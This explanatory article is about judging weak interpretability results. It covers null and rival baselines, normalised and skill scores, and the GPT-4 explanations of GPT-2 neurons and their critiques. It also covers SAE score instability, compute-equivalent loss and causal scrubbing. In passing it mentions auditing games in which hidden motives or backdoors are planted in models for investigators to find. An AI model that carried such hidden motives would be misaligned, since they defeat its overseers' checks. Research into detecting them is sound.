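# When the best interpretability method is still a poor one: how to judge and report such results

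## What it means for the best available method to perform badly

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called parameters, until the network's outputs are good. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody writes down how the finished network turns a question into an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training, partly out of scientific curiosity and partly because testing behaviour alone can miss faults that appear only in situations the testers did not think of.

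The leading interpretability methods often beat every published alternative on a test but still fail it most of the time. For example, one auditing tool finds a model's hidden motive in 12–15% of runs, while other tools do so in under 3%. It is accurate to say both that this tool succeeds at least four times as often as any other and that it fails in more than four out of five runs.

### What the methods produce

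The target model is the network under study. As it processes text or an image, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer.

An importance map marks the parts of the input that mattered most to an output. For an image classifier, a common method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the prediction would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such a map doesn't show how the network represents those pixels or what it does with them. To find out, other methods examine the network's internal activations. A neuron is, roughly, one position in the activation, and researchers label it by collecting the inputs that activate it most and summarising what they have in common. But many neurons are polysemantic,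 meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, so no short label fits them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units than neurons. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The motive is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has dimensions, and gets away with it because few of them are present at once. The SAE's encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a much longer list $z$, nearly all of it zeros. Its decoder $D$ then adds up dictionary entries, each one a direction in the space of activations, in the amounts listed in $z$. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

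$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises the total activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Barez and colleagues report that a typical dictionary for a network's middle layers has four to eight times as many entries as the activation has numbers. One variant limits how many entries may be active at once, commonly to between 32 and 150.

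This objective has no term for meaning. Training produces unlabeled dictionary entries, so someone still has to read the texts that activate an entry and guess what it represents. Sparsity can even make entries harder to interpret. An entry that activates on words beginning with "e" may stop activating on "elephant" once the dictionary has a separate entry for elephants, because the objective penalizes two active entries more than one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this effect as one reason to doubt that a sparser description is always easier to interpret.

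A circuit is a part of a network's wiring that is supposed to perform the computation behind one behaviour. In the textbook example, a small two-layer language model is given the sequence A B C A B and predicts C, repeating the earlier pattern. It uses two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. The other head, working from the second B, uses that information to attend to the position of C and retrieve C.

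The most recent family of methods uses a language model to turn an activation into sentences. In one version, researchers fine-tune the language model on activations paired with questions and answers about them, until it can answer a new question, such as what tone the coming reply will have, from the activation alone.

### Why there is no answer key

A photo classifier is easy to score because people have labelled the photos, but there are no such labels for an explanation of the classifier. The closest equivalent would be documentation of the algorithm that the network runs, and nobody would need the explanation if that documentation existed.

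A sensible-looking theme in the texts that activate a direction is weak evidence that the network uses that direction. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators texts that strongly activated given directions inside BERT, an early language model. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions also often yield sensible-looking themes.

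Careful experiments do not always settle the matter either. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues described the algorithm the networks had learned. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that covers both. The accounts differed even though these were toy networks and the task has exact mathematics behind it. Several mechanisms can fit every observation of one behaviour, and the right level of description may depend on what the researcher wants it for. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations "admit objective ground truth" at all.

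Researchers work around the gap in two ways. Some test methods on models where part of the answer is known. They compile a known program into the weights of a toy network and check whether a method recovers it, or they train a behaviour or motive into a larger model and have an investigator look for it, which is called an auditing game. Others test predictions that should hold if a method's output is correct. A correct label for a neuron should predict when the neuron fires, and a faithful reconstruction of an activation should leave the model working when it replaces the original. The scores from all these tests are proxies for how well a method explains a model. A method that recovers a program from a toy network may fail on a full-sized model, and a reconstruction may preserve a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model works.

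### Three questions about one score

If a method scores 14% on a test of this kind, we can ask whether it is better than nothing, whether it is better than the other methods, and whether it is good enough for its intended use. It is easy to answer one of these questions and leave the reader to assume the answers to the other two.

To show that a method is better than nothing, researchers need a null baseline, which is the score of something that carries no information about the target model, such as a random or blank output. This score is often well above zero. Probes, for instance, are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as part of speech, off an activation, and a flexible enough probe can learn almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed in 2019 to train the same probe on a control task with random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy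 on the real task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, most of the 97% reflects the probe's own capacity to memorise.

Claiming that a method is better than the alternatives requires a rival baseline, which is the score of the best other way to do the same job, including simple ways that never look inside the model. An auditor with white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, should outperform an auditor with black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs. When a tool is meant to help a person or an automated agent, the relevant measure is uplift, or how much better they do the task with the tool than without it. "State of the art" means only the best result published so far on a given test. That result may still be bad, and its significance depends on how strong the competing methods were.

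Barez and colleagues complain that many papers skip these comparisons. They recommend testing a method against random directions in activation space, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), individual neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. These baselines serve different purposes. Beating random directions shows that a method carries some information, whereas a supervised probe is a serious competitor that may outperform the method.

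Whether a method is "good enough" must be judged against an absolute standard, a level of performance set by the task rather than by what other methods achieve. If a laboratory must catch nine backdoors in ten before it can responsibly release a model, that requirement stays the same even if every known tool catches only one in ten. Such levels are hard to justify from first principles, and Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds in their framework may lack theoretical grounding. Sharkey and colleagues consider the highest test of an interpretability tool to be a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks that have not been cherry-picked. This test is demanding but still relative, so a method can pass it and be nearly useless if all the baselines are useless.

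### Putting a score on a scale

One more term makes it possible to place a score between bad and good. The ceiling is the best score that the test allows, given its noise and the information available. The normalised score is then the share of the distance from null baseline to ceiling that a method covers:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{null}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{null}} .$$

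The score is 0 for a method that matches the null, 1 for one that reaches the ceiling, and negative for one that does worse than the null.

Weather forecasters call the same fraction a skill score, with a reference forecast in place of the null and a perfect forecast as the ceiling. The reference may be climatology (the average for that place and date) or persistence (tomorrow will be like today). Both contain real information about the weather, so matching them, which earns a score of zero, is much harder than matching noise. The choice of reference can change the score a lot. Suppose it rains on 5% of days in a desert town, and a forecaster is right about rain 96% of the time. The forecaster's skill score is (96 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.92 against a coin toss, which is right half the time, but only (96 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 0.20 against always predicting "dry", which is right on 95% of days.

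Loss recovery, a common score for SAEs, depends on the baseline researchers choose. They replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's loss, its average prediction error. The score places that loss on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss after the activations are replaced with a baseline. Barez and colleagues list three baselines, which are zeros, the activations' average value, and random noise. In a made-up example, an intact model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 with the reconstructions. If zeros raise the loss to 9.0, the SAE recovers 95%. If the average value raises it only to 5.0, the same SAE recovers 85%, because the 0.3 increase is a larger share of the gap between the baseline and the intact model.

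### Fourteen faults in a hundred

Suppose researchers take 100 copies of a model and plant one fault in each, chosen from the same list of 100 possible faults. An investigator who gets one guess per copy names the right fault in 14 copies with the new tool and in 3 with the best rival tool. Random guessing would get one right on average. An expert with full access to the model and its training records gets 60 right.

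| Figure | Calculation | Result | Headline it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the rival | 14 / 3 | 4.7 | Nearly five times as effective as the next best tool |
| Difference from the rival | 14 − 3 | 11 points | One extra fault found for every nine models |
| Normalised score, expert as ceiling | (14 − 1) / (60 − 1) | 0.22 | More than a fifth of the way from guesswork to expert |
| Normalised score, perfection as ceiling | (14 − 1) / (100 − 1) | 0.13 | About an eighth of the way to solving the problem |
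| Skill score, rival as reference and expert as ceiling | (14 − 3) / (60 − 3) | 0.19 | Closes a fifth of the gap that the best tool had left |
| Misses | 100 − 14 | 86 | Overlooks six faults in seven |

All six headlines are true. The ratio makes the method look best, but it is large mostly because the rival scored so low. If the scores had been 61 and 50, the difference would still be 11 points, but the ratio would be 1.2.

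The counts are also samples, and small ones. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed share $\hat p$ out of $n$ trials:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

The Wilson interval suits low counts better than the usual "plus or minus" formula, which for 3 in 100 would stretch below zero. For the new tool, which found 14 of 100 faults, the interval runs from about 8.5% to 22%. For the rival, which found 3, it runs from about 1% to 8.5%. The two ranges barely meet, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The ratio would be 7 if the rival had found two faults and 2.8 if it had found five. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 16 for the ratio and from about 3 to 19 points for the difference. The rival is also hard to tell from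 a guesser, who would find three or more faults about 8% of the time, so "nearly five times the best rival" may mean nearly five times a rate close to chance.

Whether 14 in 100 is good enough depends on the use. Suppose that half of the models awaiting release contain a fault of this kind, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. Any fault it reports is then real, but a clean result lowers the chance that the model has a fault only from 50% to 46%. A team could use the tool to find leads to follow up, but not to certify models as sound. The assumption about false alarms matters a good deal, and the score of 14 does not show how often the tool would flag a sound model, because it counts only models with faults.

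### Where a low score comes from

A method can score low for reasons other than its own flaws. For example, people who use SAEs often look for the dictionary entry that matches a useful concept and find that there is none. Sharkey and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for this.

Sometimes a method performs badly for reasons its makers can fix. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. An SAE's dictionary may also be too small to hold every concept of interest.

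A method can also score badly because the test's labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE latent that tracked whether English sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the official labels in CoLA, a standard dataset for that task. Grading the latent against those labels would count it as wrong in some cases where it was right. Such errors lower the score that a perfectly accurate method would get, so a researcher who assumes that score is 100% will underestimate every method on the test.

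A method may also perform badly because the target model doesn't contain what the test looks for. A person doing modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, might carry digits. Researchers trained a small transformer on the same task and discovered, only after reverse-engineering it, that it used Fourier transforms. A search for a "carry" feature in that network should find nothing, but a benchmark designed to reward finding one would score that correct result as a failure.

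Researchers can't separate these causes from a single score, but they can with further experiments. They can retrain the dictionary on different data, or re-mark a sample of the failures by hand. They can also train a supervised probe for the missing concept. If a simple linear probe detects it easily, the information is probably there and the SAE missed it. A more flexible probe is weaker evidence, since it may be computing the concept itself. In the invented test, the 40 faults that the expert missed would be worth checking in these ways before treating 60 as the ceiling. If the planting had failed in 30 of the copies, those copies would contain no fault to find, and the tool's score would be 14 out of 70, or 20%.

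## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. They published an explanation and a score for each of its 307,200 neurons. Nobody had explained neurons on this scale before, and most of the scores were poor. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the scoring method, now mostly on SAE features.

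### From activations to a score

GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, have 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first steps of the pipeline. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts from the training data through the model, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation next to each, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the neuron fires on "togetherness" and "town", and the description is "phrases related to community".

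A second model, the simulator, then received the description and some excerpts without their activations. Its job was to predict the neuron's activation at every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. This simulator was also GPT-4. The researchers took the probability $P_t(k)$ that it gave to each number $k$ at token $t$ and computed the expected value:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, P_t(k).$$

The score is the correlation between these simulated activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

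$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s \, \sigma_a}.$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and an explanation unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the neuron's activations that the simulation accounts for, after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation and a score of 0.12 to about 1.4%.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no strong activations. The published scores therefore use ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. This makes the test easier, because much of an explanation's score comes just from separating the top five from the random five.

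### How low the scores were

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number of neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total.

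The average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, course notes on the study, report that scores fall deeper in the network. Lee and colleagues found most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons in the early layers. They also re-ran the original prompt on ten random neurons from each layer, with GPT-4 as explainer and a GPT-3.5 model as simulator, and got an average score of 0.12.

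OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. The team also compared the scores of GPT-4's explanations with those of a lookup table, which stores a neuron's average activation for each token and ignores the surrounding text. This baseline is useful because an explanation that can't beat the table may just be a list of words. One of the researchers also used token baselines to look for neurons that respond to context, and found some that respond to similes.

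OpenAI based its case for the method on how it could improve. The team could raise scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanation, by using a larger explainer, or by training the target model with a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output). The announcement called it promising that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development", but the study's own scaling results give this mixed support. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores rise slowly as the explainer grows and plummet as the target model grows. A laboratory that uses its newest model to explain that same model gets both effects. OpenAI acknowledged that the method had "a long way to go" before it could reveal behaviour such as dishonesty.

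### What a low score means

If a neuron's explanation scores 0.12, GPT-4 may have written a bad explanation, the simulator may have misapplied a good one, or the neuron's behavior may be impossible to describe in a sentence. The study contains some evidence on each possibility.

Some of the explanations were worse than they had to be, since human writers and a round of revision both produced better ones. To test the explainer against known answers, the team built "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns designed around a role they chose in advance. Lee and colleagues gave all 19 puzzles to GPT-4 and measured how close its answers came to the true ones, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). With OpenAI's prompt, GPT-4 averaged 0.856 and the weaker GPT-3.5 averaged 0.842.

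Nearly everything scores high on this measure, so these numbers may be less impressive than they sound. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's explanations of random neurons with the ones OpenAI had published and found a similarity of 0.817, even though most random neurons have no good explanation. To know whether 0.856 is a good result, we would need a null baseline, such as the similarity between an answer and the solution to a different puzzle.

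The simulator was another weakness. It improved with size but did not reach human performance, so some explanations were probably better than their scores. Lee and colleagues' human ratings are consistent with this. Five of the paper's authors rated explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation. They gave GPT-4's explanations with the original prompt 4.4 out of 5, but the simulated score on neurons chosen in the same way was only 0.23. Either the simulator failed to use good explanations, or the raters were too easily satisfied by explanations that looked right.

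The third possibility, that the neuron has no short explanation, is likely for many neurons because so many are polysemantic. Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. They started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it. Then they held the simulator's predictions fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, and repeated both steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of neurons scored below 0.718 under the original method.

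So the same explainer and simulator can get high scores when the thing to be explained is easy to describe, which is good evidence that they were not the only problem. But 0.718 is less impressive than it looks, because once the predictions are fixed, finding the direction that correlates best with them is a linear regression. The procedure resembles training a probe for whatever concept GPT-4 has named, and it selects directions for being easy to describe. We can't tell from this result how much of the layer such directions cover, or whether the network uses them. It would also help to run the same search in a network with random weights as a null baseline. Researchers have since run a similar test on partly random SAEs and found that they can score nearly as well as trained ones.

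### Testing the best explanations

A high score has its own problems, and the OpenAI team checked for one of them with a more expensive measure called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model was running, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]} .$$

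Here $m(x)$ is the model's predictions for text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the average over the text of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is normalised, with the average activation as the null and the intact model as the ceiling. The ablation and correlation scores tend to rise together, so the team mostly used correlation, which takes less compute. But even explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only about 0.6 on the mix of top and random excerpts, and 0.3 on random excerpts alone.

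Huang and colleagues tested the explanations more directly. They drew 300 at random from those that scored at least 0.8, so they were testing the method at its best. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation.

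On average, neurons fired on 0.64 of the phrases that fit their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 0.50 of the neurons' firings (recall). According to its explanation, one neuron fires on days of the week, but it fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and not on "Thursday" in another. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons, so the explanations do carry information about their neurons.

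Huang and colleagues then tested whether groups of neurons with similar explanations would do better. They trained a linear probe to detect the explained concept from the activations of one or more neurons, and compared neurons with matching explanations to random neurons from the same layer.

| Neurons and method | F1, matching neurons | F1, random neurons | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
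| 1 neuron, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 neurons, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 neurons, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 neurons, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The last row has the highest F1 score, but the explanations contribute almost nothing to it, since a probe on 16 random neurons does nearly as well. A paper that reported only the second column would suggest that grouping neurons makes the explanations more useful.

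An explanation can score above 0.8 and still often be wrong because the excerpts used for scoring may not contain the text that would expose its errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, five random excerpts will miss it about 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. All 300 came from the narrow range above 0.8, so the score may still help distinguish good explanations from terrible ones, but it didn't help in choosing among the best.

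The second test was whether changing a neuron's activation changes the model's answers in the way its explanation implies. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on this text again, but give one neuron the activation it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran experiments like this on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. These categories cover 27% of the explanations. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the model's answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons did. Only the explanations about numbers did better. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

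OpenAI had stated that its explanations cover only what makes a neuron fire, not its effects on the rest of the network, so judging them by those effects could be unfair. Huang and colleagues also tested a baseline with the same limitation, which picked the neurons that fired on the relevant tokens in the test inputs and not on the others. It did far better than GPT-4's explanations on every task, so knowing when neurons fire was enough to find ones that mattered, at least in groups of hundreds. However, the baseline used activations on the test inputs themselves, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations from general text.

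Part of the problem is vague wording. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary English is precise enough to explain neurons and suggest something closer to a programming language. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of language models, still uses English but has modified OpenAI's prompt. Since May 2025, the prompt has included instructions for the explainer to be more concise and leave out such phrases.

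### Better scores, and whether they hold

Researchers have improved on the 2023 method in several ways, and some claim to lead the field. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text and a short list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. That is a statistically significant 30% gain over what they call the state of the art, but both scores are very poor. With GPT-4 as explainer, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, and the difference was not significant.

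*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles polysemantic neurons by having several language-model agents work on the explanation, and reports significantly higher correlations than methods that write an explanation in one pass. More human checking is another option, but it is expensive and still imprecise. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes a planned crowd-sourced study with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per explanation, with an expected error of 20–25% in the estimated correlation. At that price, checking one explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's MLP neurons would cost about $676,000.

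*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) raised a more basic problem with these comparisons. It measured how much automatic interpretability scores depend on choices unrelated to the method under test. The study compared three SAE designs, using SAE features (entries in an SAE's dictionary) from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It also varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. Together, these four choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE design did, for both models and all four kinds of score tested. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE design for less than 7%.

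To see whether the same features keep their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and the second term in the denominator is the variance in a single feature's score when the conditions change. An ICC near 1 means that each feature's score stays about the same across conditions, and an ICC near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. They call any ICC below 0.5 poor. The table gives the ICC for simulation scores and for detection scores, where a language model only has to decide whether a feature is active somewhere in an excerpt.

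| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording an explanation changes its score little, as one would hope, but drawing new examples from the same corpus changes it greatly. On both measures, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret, since a feature may really work differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. But the scores were also unstable between two corpora of general web text.

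If a score is partly luck, some units rank near the top because they were lucky, and the top scores will tend to fall on a second test. This is a serious problem for anyone who selects individual features or neurons by score. It may have happened to the GPT-2 neurons that had scored above 0.35 and averaged 0.23 when Lee and colleagues retested them, although the weaker simulator could also explain the drop. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test GPT-2's neurons, and they used only one layer in each model and one scoring model, so we don't know how far their percentages apply elsewhere. But OpenAI's scores rest on only ten excerpts per neuron.

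Averages over many features are safer, because chance differences in which features were sampled mostly cancel out. In the comparison of SAE designs on Pythia-160M, the largest gap in simulation scores was 0.44 standard deviations. With 100 to 267 features per condition, that is roughly three to five standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of features alone. But the gap between the same two designs was only 0.01 on another score, called fuzzing. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M also varied between 0.567 and 0.705 depending on the corpus, with no change in the SAE. A method that scores 0.68 on one corpus may therefore not be better than a method that scores 0.60 on another.

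These SAE averages of 0.57 and more are not directly comparable with the 0.12 for GPT-2's neurons, because the target models, excerpts, explainers and simulators differ. The two numbers therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to SAEs. To show that one method beats another, researchers need to run both through the same pipeline. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws, and being wary of any score whose ICC is below 0.5 or whose top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also want papers to state the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer model. For a method such as NeuronScope, it would be useful to report both its lead over single-pass explanations on the same neurons across several draws and its average score, because even a large, repeatable lead over 0.12 can leave most of a neuron's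 behaviour unexplained.

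## How much of a model's performance its explanations recover

The strictest test of an explanation is to use it in place of the part of the model it explains. OpenAI's ablation scoring did this for single neurons. Researchers can also do it for a whole layer, or for a claim about how an entire network solves a task. If the explanation covers everything that matters, the model performs as well as before. This standard is absolute because the comparison is with the intact model rather than with other methods.

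### Why 90% can be a bad score

The usual measure is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the model's loss after replacing the part's activations with zeros or another baseline, $L_{\text{patched}}$ is its loss after replacing them with the explanation's predictions, and $L_{\text{original}}$ is the intact model's loss. The first section showed how much this score depends on the baseline. Even with a fixed baseline, the last few points are much harder to gain than the first ninety.

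Suppose an intact language model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 after ablation and to 2.8 with the explanation in place. Loss recovered is (10.0 − 2.8) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 90%. To find out whether 2.8 is any good, we can ask how large a model would get that loss by ordinary training. Loss tends to fall with training compute along a power law, so suppose that for this family of models

$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.15},$$

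where $C_0$ is the compute that went into the intact model and 1.5 is the loss that no amount of training removes, since text is partly unpredictable. Solving for $C$ gives the compute-equivalent loss, the share of the original training compute that would produce a model as good as the patched one:

$$\frac{C}{C_0} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - 1.5}{0.5}\right)^{-1/0.15} .$$

| Loss recovered | Patched loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
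|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.17% |
| 95% | 2.40 | 2% |
| 98% | 2.16 | 16% |
| 99% | 2.08 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 2.008 | 90% |

At 90%, the patched model is only as good as one trained with about a six-hundredth of the compute. Ablation removes grammar, common words and everything else that even tiny models learn, which accounts for most of the gap between 2.0 and 10.0. Everything the large model has learned that the tiny one hasn't falls in the last tenth of the scale. The numbers are invented, and a different power law would change the right-hand column, but the pattern holds whenever ablation hurts performance far more than shrinking the model would.

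### The GPT-4 autoencoder

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued for reporting the compute needed to train a model to the same loss, rather than the fraction of loss recovered. They trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. They gave this figure only in a footnote because zeroing the activations is such a destructive baseline.

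The 10% figure in some ways overstates how much of the model's performance the explanations recover. The swap took place at one point, five-sixths of the way through the network, and the layers before and after it ran unchanged. Explaining the whole model would require replacing many layers, and the errors would probably add up. The SAE also supplied numbers rather than written descriptions. Written descriptions would lose more, as they did for GPT-2's neurons.

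A bigger dictionary would help, but perhaps not enough. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs, as a share of the variance in the activations. One of its two terms shrinks as the dictionary grows. The other depends only on $k$, the number of entries that may be active at once:

$$e^{-1.32 \, - \, 0.085 \ln k} .$$

For $k = 128$ this is about 0.18, so if the formula holds beyond the sizes they tried, an SAE of this design would miss about 18% of the variance however large its dictionary. Some of that may be noise that GPT-4 doesn't use, in which case missing it matters little. The team raised noise as a possible cause but didn't settle the question. They also found that larger target models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, which would make it harder to repeat this work on the much bigger models that have replaced GPT-4.

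Even perfect recovery would not prove that anyone understood the layer. As Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active entry at a time could reconstruct every possible activation without explaining any of them, by giving each its own entry. A complete explanation must therefore score high on this test, but a high score means little without some limit on how long or obscure the explanation can be.

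Compute is also a suitable unit for models that developers train to be interpretable from the start, for instance by forcing most of their weights to zero. Nothing is swapped out in this case, so the measure is the extra compute needed for training. In a discussion under *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a developer of one such method responded to an estimate that it lags ordinary training by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The developer called the estimate "quite pessimistic" because the team had hardly tried to make the method efficient. The developer doubted that it would ever catch up, but thought an interpretable model 100 times behind the frontier, or roughly one GPT generation, would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence.

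### Causal scrubbing

An SAE's reconstruction can replace an activation without any claim about what the activation does. To test such a claim, researchers need to know which changes to the model should leave its performance intact if the claim is true. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022) turned this kind of test into a general procedure.

In the post's running example, a small network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't matter.

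1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7). Its label is the one the network will have to predict. Both checks succeed, so D should report "yes".
2. Start from the output and work backwards. D matters only through its answer, so draw another input on which the answer is also "yes", say (8, 0, 4).
3. Do the same for the parts that feed D. A now needs any input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). B needs any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 8).
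4. For C, which supposedly doesn't matter, draw any input at all.
5. Run A, B and C on their separate inputs, pass their activations to D, and compare the network's output with the label of the reference input.
6. Repeat many times and compare the average loss with the intact network's.

If the hypothesis is right, these swaps remove nothing the network needs, so the loss stays the same. If C does matter, or if A responds to more than whether the first number exceeds 3, the swaps scramble that information and the loss rises. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass.

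Researchers replace a part's activation with one from a random input because the replacement is typical of what later layers receive but carries no information about the current input. This is closer to what they mean when they say a part doesn't matter. Setting the part to zero, or to its average, tests whether the network can do without it, and may push later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use.

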